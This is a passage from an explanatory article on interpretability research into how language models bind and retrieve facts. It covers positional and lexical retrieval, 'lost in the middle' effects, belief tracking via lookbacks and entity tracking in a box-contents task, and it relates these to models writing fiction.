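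The positional mechanism could weaken on longer lists because they contain more groups or because they contain more tokens. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups until they were as long as a list of 20. The results for the padded lists were still much like those for short lists, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens, at least at these lengths. A probe also distinguished the middle groups less accurately as the number of groups grew. The results held when the researchers chose the wording of each clause at random from 12 phrasings, such as "was left in" and "ended up in".

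These numbers come from patches that make the mechanisms point to different answers. In an ordinary text, Tim's place in the list, his name and the pointer to "tea" all lead to the same word. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer they agreed on. The 20 percent therefore means that a correct answer about a fact in the middle of a long list depends on the lexical or reflexive mechanism working, not that the model is right only 20 percent of the time.

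### A formula for combining the mechanisms

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that predicts the model's answers after a patch. Suppose the list has n groups, and let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

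The first term is a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on group i_P, so that group gets the highest positional score and its neighbours get some too. The weight w_pos sets the overall strength of the curve, and its width σ depends on where in the list the centre lies:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The other two terms each raise the score of only one group. The lexical weight is multiplied by 1{i = i_L}, which equals one for the group that the lexical mechanism points to and zero for every other group. The reflexive weight is applied in the same way to group i_R. Both weights can vary with the group's place in the list. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

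For the patch described above, i_P is 2, i_L is 1 and i_R is 3, which gives

- ale: w_pos · N(1; 2, σ²) + w_lex[1]
- jam: w_pos · N(2; 2, σ²)
- pie: w_pos · N(3; 2, σ²) + w_ref[3]
- tea: w_pos · N(4; 2, σ²)

The width σ controls how much position affects the choice, as two invented values show. If σ is 0.5, the bell curve is 0.80 at "jam" and 0.11 at both "ale" and "pie", so position clearly favours "jam". If σ is 3, the curve is about 0.13 at all three, so the lexical and reflexive weights determine the choice. In the fitted formula, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again towards the end.

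To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of all 8,000 possible combinations of the three indices in a list of 20. They used 70 percent of the resulting probability distributions for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task.

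| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position with no spread | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
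| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scores 0.95, the position-only account 0.44 and a uniform guess 0.50. Position alone does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. Removing the lexical term barely changes the score when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the reflexive term barely changes it when the answer comes last. This matches the patching results.

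The full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95 when the researchers fitted it to the sports task and to Qwen 2.5 7B. The position-only account did better in Qwen than elsewhere, at 0.51 to 0.57, but this was still about level with a uniform guess. The full formula fits well even though it omits some interactions that the patches revealed, such as the reflexive mechanism suppressing the lexical one when the two point to nearby groups. It also requires a numbered list, which makes it difficult to apply to fiction.

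### Up to 10,000 tokens of filler text

In the experiment closest to long prose, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups. They wrote 1,000 sentences that introduce nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact" and "this logic is easy to follow", and inserted more and more of them after each group, up to 500 tokens each time. With 20 groups, this makes about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short story. They then patched the last token as before, using Gemma 2 2B and the task about objects in boxes.

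Little changed even when filler had made the text ten times as long. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism determined fewer of the answers and the positional mechanism slightly more. Mixed cases, in which the answer lies near the group that the positional mechanism points to, also became slightly more common. The answers in these cases spread more widely around that group, so the positional mechanism was less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the very first group, while the second half kept more of it.

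So the model relied less on the mechanism that identifies a single item and more on one that had become vaguer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from its beginning or end. A search by name can find its target anywhere in the text, but the positional signal is vaguest away from the ends, so it is more likely to lead the model to a neighbouring item there.

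The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from one small model on one task, and the experiment measured which mechanism determined the answer after a patch, not how often the model answered incorrectly without a patch. The weak region was also in the first half of the list rather than around its centre.

Some of the loss might come from the text exceeding Gemma 2's limits. A model's context window is the longest text it is designed to take in, and *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) puts Gemma 2's at about 8,000 tokens. Half of the model's layers also attend only to the nearest 4,096 tokens, according to *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), so in a 10,000-token text they cannot attend from the question at the end to anything in the first half. A model with a larger window might not show this part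 of the loss at the same length.

### "Lost in the middle" in recent models

Nelson Liu and colleagues described the effect in 2023. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. With GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when that document was in the middle of the set.

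The drop in this kind of test has since become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents per question. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, and DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was 6.2 points. The differences between positions shrank further when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found no effect of position in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even when the text nearly filled the context window.

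Studies disagree partly because they fill the context window to different degrees. Veseli and colleagues tested six open models and found the effect strongest when the text filled no more than half the window. In fuller windows, the models lost their advantage on early information but kept it on late information, so accuracy depended mainly on distance from the end. The filler experiment's weak first half looks more like this pattern than the original effect.

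Accuracy also depends on the surrounding text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text. When the rest of the text was unrelated news and encyclopedia prose, three of the five models tested this way scored within 4 points as well in the middle as at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. When the filler was other, unanswered mathematics problems, all nine models did worse in the middle. For the four newest, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, the drop ranged from 16 to 56 points. In the five older models, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle were correct answers to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end.

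That experiment moved the task rather than a fact the model needed, so some models may have been unsure which problem to solve. Each condition also had only 50 problems. Still, the difference between the two kinds of filler was large, which suggests that similarity between passages can do more harm than length. The effect of position also varies with the kind of question. On *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy was lowest in the middle for questions about words and paragraphs but highest there when models had to fill in a missing sentence.

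Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the effect mathematically from the design of transformers and finds it before any training. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, attribute it to training that rewards models for recalling both distant and recent information. Further training on long texts reduced the effect in one of Tencent's Hunyuan models, according to *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026). These findings don't rule out the explanation based on retrieval mechanisms, because design and training could produce the bias, which could appear inside the model as a blurred positional signal.

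### The balance of mechanisms in newer models

The three mechanisms also exist in newer models, but in different proportions. Enouen and Galhotra applied the same kind of patch to 22 open models and compared two ways of encoding token positions. Older designs such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 encode them the same way in every attention layer. Newer ones such as Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3 vary the method between layers, and some layers may receive no explicit positions.

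The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models of the older kind, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in all nine of the newer kind. The positional share ranged from 65 percent in the largest Qwen 2.5 model to 22 percent in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

To isolate the cause, Enouen and Galhotra compared small networks that differed only in their attention design. Removing explicit positions from the layers that see the whole text roughly halved the ratio of positional to other retrieval. It also lowered a probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list from 95 to 83 percent, though the probe could still read which object belonged with the item 99 percent of the time.

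This change makes retrieval less accurate when items resemble each other. In one test, the text contained four values, each with a four-word label, and the network had to return the value for one label. When the labels shared two words, the network with positions in every layer was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the network without positions in its whole-text layers. But when the task was to return several values for the same label, the second network scored 81 percent and the first 35 percent. By analogy, a model that relies less on position might be better at gathering all the details about Ruth in a novel but worse at separating her from a cousin called Ruth Ann, though nobody has tested this on characters.

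### How far filler text resembles a story

Filler text increases the distance between a fact and the point where the model needs it, but adds no characters or objects that the model could confuse. A story adds both distance and similar, competing material, and the experiments with padded lists and mathematics problems suggest that the competing material causes more difficulty. For example, a novel will probably describe several other people's eyes between the first description of Ruth's eyes and chapter nine, which makes 10,000 tokens of fiction harder in this respect than 10,000 tokens of filler.

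Names also work differently in the lists, where each one belongs to one group and appears once before the question. In a novel, "Ruth" appears hundreds of times, near her eyes, her coat, the key and the boathouse. A lexical search for "Ruth" would find all of these, so the model also has to select the right kind of fact. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) raises this problem with earlier accounts of binding in general, and proposes that models arrange facts in something like a grid, with a cell for each combination of an entity and a relation, such as Ruth and eye colour.

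Stories often use a pronoun instead of a name. If the text reads "her eyes were green", the model has to work out that "her" means Ruth before it can link the colour to the name. None of the list experiments includes this step. Resolving the pronoun is harder when two women are in the scene and the model has to track both. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models can represent the current and the previous entity at a single token, in largely separate directions, but that the tested models made only limited use of the information about the previous one.

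It is also unclear what the positional mechanism would count in a story. "Joe loves jam" is the second group in its list, but a description of Ruth's eyes has no such position. A model might count characters in order of appearance, or descriptions within a scene, or nothing that remains useful after a few pages. If the positional signal is weaker in fiction than in lists, the model would have to rely more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and the lexical mechanism lost influence in the filler experiment as the text grew.

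Repetition, by contrast, can make a fact easier to retrieve. The filler experiment gives each fact only once, whereas a novelist may mention Ruth's green eyes in chapters one, four and eight. A model writing chapter nine can then use the latest mention, only a few pages back. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token text brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy. They repeated the task rather than a fact, but if repeating facts helps in the same way, then what matters in a novel is the distance from the last mention. A detail that appears once, such as which coat pocket holds the key, would then come closest to the conditions of the filler experiment.

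## Tracking what each character believes

A model can retrieve the right fact and still write a contradiction. In the story about the lake, Daniel saw the key go into the teapot, but he was in bed when Ruth moved it to her coat, where it was by midnight. If he looks for the key before breakfast, he should open the teapot, because going straight to the coat would mean acting on something he could not know. The model therefore has to track both where the key is and where Daniel thinks it is.

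Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In the best known, Sally puts something away and leaves the room, and Anne moves it while Sally is out. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports results for 41 open models on a task of this kind. Models and people were both more likely to name the original location when the character had missed the move, but the effect was considerably larger in people. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model arrives at such an answer.

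### Two characters and two containers

Activation patching needs pairs of stories that differ in one respect, and ordinary false-belief stories rarely allow this. If opening a gate causes a flood, for example, the rest of the story no longer makes sense when the gate stays closed. Prakash and colleagues therefore used templates to write their own dataset, CausalToM (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think). In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must then say what Bob or Carla believes the bottle or the cup contains.

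Under the prompt's instructions, characters form beliefs only from actions they perform or observe, and the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief. Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, while Bob's belief about it is unknown. A second version of the task adds sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he also believes that the cup contains coffee.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95 percent of the questions correctly without the added sentences and 92 percent with them. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly, so the results describe only how it reaches correct answers.

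No character in these restaurant stories has a false belief. The contents of a container never change after someone fills it, so a character either knows what is inside or doesn't. The first version of the task is therefore closer to the earlier binding experiments than to the Sally and Anne story, except that the model has to link three things (a character, a container and a drink) and reject incorrect combinations.

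### The binding lookback and the answer lookback

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern of retrieval at several points in the model and named it a lookback. It has four parts:

- The source reference is a piece of information that identifies something in the text, such as "second character".
- The address is a copy of the source reference that the model stores at a later token.
- The payload is the information stored next to the address, which the model may need later.
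- The pointer is another copy of the source reference, at the token where the model needs the payload.

An attention head forms its query from the pointer and a key from the address. The two match because they come from the same source, so the head attends to the token with the address and copies the payload to the pointer's position. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern because they read a text before it is clear which facts they will need. A model can store facts under addresses as it reads and create a pointer only when a question requires one.

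In the restaurant story, the source references are order IDs. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct proceeds as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" in the story hold the order IDs "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at "coffee" holds copies of both as an address. The payload beside them is coffee's own order ID, "second drink".
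3. The question names Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 the model has moved their order IDs to the final token as pointers. These match the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. In layers 34 to 52, the final token holds "second drink", which now serves as a pointer itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, that pointer leads to the token with the same order ID, and the model retrieves the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

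The ranges overlap because each comes from a separate experiment and covers the layers where one patch changes the answer. A question about Bob and the cup would produce the pointers "first character" and "second object", which together match neither drink's address. In line with this, Prakash and colleagues could turn an "unknown" answer into a drink by changing only the character's order ID.

### A patch that produces a third answer

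The evidence for step 4 comes from a patching experiment. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In a second story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Each story ends with a question about what Carla believes the cup contains, and the model answers "coffee" to the first and "tea" to the second. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

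When they patched a layer after 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected, because the vector already contains the finished answer by then. But when they patched a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was not its answer to either story.

| What the copied vector might hold | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | coffee |
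| "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| The word "tea" | tea |
| "First drink" | beer |

Only the last possibility predicts "beer". Tea is the first drink in the second story, and its order ID leads to beer in the original. The second story never mentions beer, so the copied vector cannot have contained that word. The model must have used the vector as a pointer to a word in the original story.

Similar patches support the earlier steps. To test for the address, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then copied the vector at "beer" from the reversed version to "beer" in the original, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the words' order IDs but not the words themselves, and in layers 33 to 38 it switched the answer to the other drink. In the first version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported that a 14-dimensional subspace was enough for this effect.

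Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from one source. If they do, changing the order IDs at the characters and containers should alter both copies together, so that they still match and the answer stays the same. The answer did stay the same. When the researchers also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the other drink.

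The table also rules out the lexical mechanism for this task, since a search by name would have led to "coffee". *Mixing Mechanisms* found that order dominated at the two ends of a list. The result here fits that finding, because in a story with two characters, each is at one end. With the cast of a novel, a model might use the same lookbacks with something other than order IDs, such as names.

### The visibility lookback

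The second version of the task is closer to what a novelist needs, because one character learns from another's actions. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla but she cannot observe him, Bob's belief about the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this step, in which the model creates a marker, the visibility ID, at the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. The payload then lets the model use Carla's action to answer the question about Bob.

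To test this, the researchers took stories in which one character cannot observe the other and patched in vectors from versions in which the character can. Patching the sentence about visibility made the model attribute the missing knowledge to the character in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and the tokens that follow had the same effect, but only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the effect required both patches together.

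Prakash and colleagues propose that the gap appears because patching only one of the two places leaves a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse, so retrieval fails. This evidence is weaker than that for the answer lookback, because no patch here produced an answer that only a pointer could explain. A gap could also appear if several attention heads copied the information directly at different layers, so that halfway through, neither place held all of it.

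They are not certain what the payload contains. In one experiment, they prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, and the patch became less effective, even at layers after those where the model normally retrieves the characters' order IDs. They infer that the model collects essential information about the observed character at this sentence, and speculate that this information is the character's order ID. With only two characters, they could not rule out other possibilities.

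### Larger and smaller models, and less regular stories

Of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tried on CausalToM, only three exceeded 80 percent in both versions of the task. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored 88 percent without the visibility sentences and 97 percent with them, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 96 to 91 percent when they were added. Some smaller models fell further, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropping from 95 to 72 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 72 to 31 percent.

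The researchers repeated the patches on the 405-billion-parameter Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, with 80 samples per experiment, and found the same sequence of lookbacks. In these models, they replaced whole vectors rather than searching for the smaller subspaces, because the search would have required too much computation.

They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. In one story, the answer depends on whether a character thinks some milk is oat or almond milk. Patches took effect in similar layers.

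| Patched tokens and effect | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, pointer to the answer | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| Final token, the answer itself | after 56 | after 59 |
| Sentence about visibility | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| Question and later tokens, visibility | after 31 | after 26 |

Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary because they could not construct story pairs for every experiment. They also found that the pointers occupied different subspaces in the two sets of stories. The model seems to follow a similar procedure in both, but a tool built to read pointers in restaurant stories might not find them in other fiction.

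With a third character, three containers and three drinks, all three models still succeeded when nobody could observe anyone else, but none consistently solved the version with visibility sentences. Patching the Qwen model on the version without visibility sentences again gave evidence of binding and answer lookbacks. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the opening scene at the lake already has three characters who know different things.

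### Separating belief from reality

If a story says both where the key is and where Daniel thinks it is, the model has to choose between two locations for the same key. CausalToM does not test this choice. A follow-up by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tests it with short texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red. They studied Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

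The researchers found a small subspace that holds the colour, and expected it might also mark the colour as a belief. But a subspace they identified using questions about beliefs was 87 to 95 percent as effective at changing answers about reality. They call it a value slot because it stores a value without determining whose it is. A probe could still tell perfectly, from the vector at a colour word, whether the colour was believed or real, so it found information that the component under study does not use.

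The model selects between belief and reality at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They took part of the vector at that position from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and inserted it into an ambiguous question about the cup. The answer changed from red to blue every time, rather than to the other text's colour, so the inserted part changed which value the model read but did not supply the value itself. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96 percent to zero. A separate router handles questions about reality. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations.

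Steele and colleagues also distinguish beliefs that a text states from beliefs that a reader infers from what a character saw. When they changed which of two painters an observer had seen, the inferred belief changed in about 99 percent of cases. When they added or changed a clause about visibility, stated beliefs stayed the same in at least 95 percent of cases. They conclude that only inferred beliefs need a visibility lookback. But they changed the text and did not trace the lookback inside the model, so their results support the role Prakash and colleagues give it but do not replicate the mechanism.

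Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report a different split between attention heads in the small Pythia-1B model, found by an AI system that runs interpretability experiments. In the test texts, someone holds a false belief about a real fact, such as the location of the 2026 World Cup final. Disabling one attention head reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 86 to 34 percent, while accuracy on the fact remained at 71 percent. Disabling a group of later heads cut accuracy on the fact from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on the belief to 100 percent. The model learned these facts in training, so the later heads may protect memorised knowledge. In a novel, the text usually has to supply both the truth and the belief.

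### From answering questions to writing scenes

All these experiments use direct questions about a belief or a fact. A model writing Daniel's search for the key has to apply his beliefs without being asked about them. This is harder, according to *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's stories, a dog finds an injured person in the bushes, out of its owner's sight, and the model must choose what the owner does next. Looking for the dog is plausible, but calling an ambulance requires knowledge the owner lacks. On 500 such stories, averaging 93 words, people chose correctly 92 percent of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus 69 percent and GPT-5.4 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

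Yang and colleagues also had models judge whether a longer story contained a character acting on something they couldn't have known. People were right 76 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 68 percent. The smaller gap suggests that both people and models find such errors hard to spot, so people checking a model's novel would miss some too.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested the writing itself. Each model received a record of a scene and spoke as one of its characters. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that hides a different fact and computed

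net use = share of replies naming the scene's own hidden fact − share naming the twin's

Across 11 open models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 points for speech the character could not hear. Misreading the scene explains little of this. Ten of the models nearly always answered correctly when asked whether the character understood the language, and net use was still 68 points in the scenes where they answered correctly. Asking a model to write the line as the scene's author, which is closer to writing fiction, helped little.

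Some newer commercial models largely avoid the error. GPT-6 Sol scored at most 1 point in the main tests and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the record listed only the languages the character knew. Whether a model avoids the error can also depend on irrelevant details. In one set of scenes, changing only the layout of the record raised Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech from 0 to 96 points.

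By contrast, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) attributes most of the remaining errors on belief questions to models losing track of the physical situation. The gap became much smaller when the models had a reliable record of events. Zhang's models also had a record and could usually read it, but they did not apply it when they wrote. A lookback that retrieves Daniel's belief to answer a question may therefore not be used when the model writes his next action. Nobody has yet tested this by patching a model while it writes such a scene.

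Deception requires the model to represent what one character believes about another's beliefs. To keep the sale of the boathouse secret, Ruth has to act on the fact that Daniel doesn't know about it. In preliminary tests by Steele and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 9 percent of questions about these nested beliefs correctly before instruction training and 94 percent after it. Patches on one model suggested that nested beliefs use the same value slot, and patches on another suggested a separate router. The test texts state the inner belief outright, but a reader of the lake story has to infer what Ruth thinks Daniel knows.

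Characters in novels also learn things gradually. *Staying In Character* (2026) tests role-playing agents on a benchmark of 4,386 questions from eight novels, with each question tied to a point in the story. The agent should decline to answer 1,944 of them because the character could not yet know the answer. *Narrative World Model* (2026) gives an example from a novel in which a boy seems to be playing and doing homework at once. A side character is baffled by this in chapter 26, but by chapter 38 he has seen both twins and understands that there are two boys. A model writing chapter 39 has to go by what he learned later, as it does with the new location of Ruth's key.

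## Updating a fact when the story changes it

When Ruth moves the key from the teapot to her coat, the model's vectors for the earlier sentence about the teapot don't change. The model can still get the key's location right in two ways. It could keep a running state, a record of where everything is now, and update it at each event, as readers are thought to do with a situation model. Or it could retrieve on demand, combining the old fact with the move only when the next word depends on the key. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction between maintaining a changing state and looking up earlier text, and describes attention as highly effective at lookup.

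A model that kept a running state would update the key's location once, when Ruth moves it. With retrieval on demand, the model has to distinguish current facts from outdated ones every time it needs a fact, so it can use an outdated one at any point.

### The boxes task

Much of the research on this question uses a task that Kim and Schuster designed to fix a flaw in earlier tests (*Entity Tracking in Language Models*, 2023). In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas had trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's vectors after instructions such as pouring one beaker into another. The probe was right about three quarters of the time. But each instruction changed at most two beakers, so most still had their original contents, and many others were empty. Kim and Schuster found that in the 12 percent of cases that required following a change through the text,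 the probe was right 3 percent of the time.

Their own task describes seven boxes, followed by up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. A text in this style might read:

> The letter is in Box 0, the spoon is in Box 1, the candle and the glove are in Box 2, the hammer is in Box 3, the ribbon is in Box 4, the lemon is in Box 5, the coin is in Box 6. Put the whistle into Box 4. Remove the glove from Box 2. Move the lemon in Box 5 to Box 4. Box 4 contains the

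The correct continuation lists the ribbon, the whistle and the lemon. The ribbon comes from the opening description, and the other two come from operations. The sentence about the glove doesn't affect the answer.

Kim and Schuster asked the models what each box contained after every operation and accepted an answer only if it listed exactly the right objects. The original GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 followed the changes and was still right in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations had affected the box. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of program code, in which variables keep changing value. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reran the task on models from the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 families and also found that training on code helped.

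### A circuit for boxes that do not change

The first detailed account of how a model finds an object in this task leaves the operations out. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B a description of seven boxes and asked what one of them contained. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only what one component passes to another. Working backwards from the answer, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Suppose a shorter text puts a drum in Box K, a fern in Box L and a stamp in Box M, and ends with "Box M contains the". The circuit then works as follows:

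1. At the first "M", the "structure reader" heads collect information from the clause about the stamp.
2. At the second "M", the "position detector" heads look back at the first one and pick up the object's place in the list, which is third.
3. At the final "the", the "position transmitter" heads copy that place from the second "M".
4. Also at the final "the", the "value fetcher" heads use the place to find "stamp" and copy the word into the prediction.

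The middle of this circuit carries a position in the list. The researchers took a run in which the answer was the third object and copied the output of its position heads into a run on a different list, where the answer was the first object. The model then tended to name the third object of the new list. The lookbacks, which several of the same researchers described a year later, separate pointer from content in the same way.

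When the researchers replaced the output of all other heads with its average, the circuit answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Random sets of the same number of heads scored zero. Patching the structure readers revealed no clear function, so the researchers inferred their role only from where those heads attend. Two versions of the model trained further on arithmetic reached 82 percent. They used the same circuit with more heads added, and most of the improvement came from the value fetchers.

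### Probes for one box and for all of them

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* studies the full task, including its operations. Most of its experiments use CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model further trained on code, and some use Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 70B.

If a model keeps a running state, a probe should be able to read the contents of every box from its vectors, whichever box the question is about. If the model instead gathers facts on demand, the probe should succeed only for the box in question. The researchers tested for both at the last token of the text, the final word of "Box 4 contains the". One set of 100 probes, one for each object in the dataset, predicted which box held the object, or that none did. Another set predicted only whether the object was in the box in question.

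On objects that the text mentions, the probes for all the boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The probes for the box in question came close to 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the whistle example, the vector would show that the whistle is in Box 4 and the coin is not, but would rarely show that the coin is in Box 6. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same contrast.

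The comparison is somewhat uneven, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among eight. The last token is also a poor place to look for the contents of the other boxes, because it comes after the question, when they are no longer needed. A running state should appear earlier, where the operations happen. The researchers therefore trained more probes at the box number in each operation to read what that box contained at that point. These probes found 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they reported were actually there. At the final "the", the corresponding figures were 63 and 57 percent. A box's contents are thus much easier to read after the question about that box, as retrieval on demand predicts. Simple probes cannot rule out a running state in some more complicated form.

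The researchers conclude that the model collects all the relevant sentences at once. Probes could read a box's earlier and final contents in about the same layers, though they read the earlier contents less accurately. If the model instead applied the operations one at a time from layer to layer after reading the question, probes for the earlier contents should have done best in earlier layers. For Box 4, the model would have started with the ribbon, then added the whistle and then the lemon.

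CodeLlama is weak at the full task, so these results are limited evidence about more capable models. Without worked examples in the prompt, it listed exactly the right objects for 13 percent of non-empty boxes after a single operation on the box. For many experiments, the researchers kept only texts for which the model's first word was right. Llama 3.1 70B, given two worked examples, was right 91 percent of the time after one operation and 57 percent after seven.

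### How a model puts, removes and moves an object

For a "put" operation, path patching again found four groups of heads. The groups near the end of the process share many heads with the circuit for objects in the opening description. The groups at the start share few heads with that circuit, but they also tie objects to boxes. Both circuits pass order IDs through the same subspace. The model therefore processes "Put the whistle into Box 4" much as it would the description "The whistle is in Box 4." But it has trouble combining the opening description with the operation. After one "put" operation, CodeLlama usually named either the objects from the description or the one from the operation, and gave the complete list only 19 percent of the time.

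Removals are harder to study because a successfully removed object doesn't appear in the answer. The researchers compared an object's score with and without the sentence that removes it. Adding the sentence raised the scores of nearly all the objects in the text, but the removed object gained the least, so it dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, though less, when the question was about a different box from the one in the removal sentence.

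To find the source of this effect, the researchers trained probes to classify each object-box pair as never there, there, or removed. In a sentence like "Remove the glove from Box 2", the probes could detect the removal at "glove" and, more accurately, at "2". Either token could hold the removal tag, the internal mark that later makes the model less likely to answer that the glove is in the box. To see which token matters, the researchers erased the directions the probe uses from the vector at one of the two. If the model relies on the tag at that token, it should now answer as if the glove had never left the box.

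Erasing the tag at "glove" had this effect in the early layers, but erasing it at "2" had no effect. Erasing it at "2" in many layers at once also failed, as did pushing the vector at "2" towards "there". So the probe detects the removal best at a token whose tag the model does not use for its answer.

The model's tag is at "glove", before the sentence has named a box, so it marks the glove as gone without specifying which box it left. When a later question makes the model gather candidates for Box 5, the tag counts against a glove there too. A tag for the glove and Box 2 together would count against the glove only in questions about Box 2. In principle, the model could use the opening description to work out which box the sentence is about to name, but its mistakes suggest that it does not.

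This shortcut causes no errors in the original dataset because each object appears in only one box, so removing the glove everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from Box 2. A model can score well on such texts without having learned that a removal applies to one place. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also show the effect, so it is not limited to models trained on code.

A "move" combines the other two operations. In "Move the lemon in Box 5 to Box 4", the word "lemon" carries a removal tag and the number "4" carries a tag for the lemon's presence there. Erasing the removal tag makes the model treat the lemon as still in Box 5, while erasing the presence tag stops it from placing the lemon in Box 4. The removal tag counts against the lemon being in any box, including Box 4, so the presence tag presumably has to outweigh it for the model to answer correctly about Box 4.

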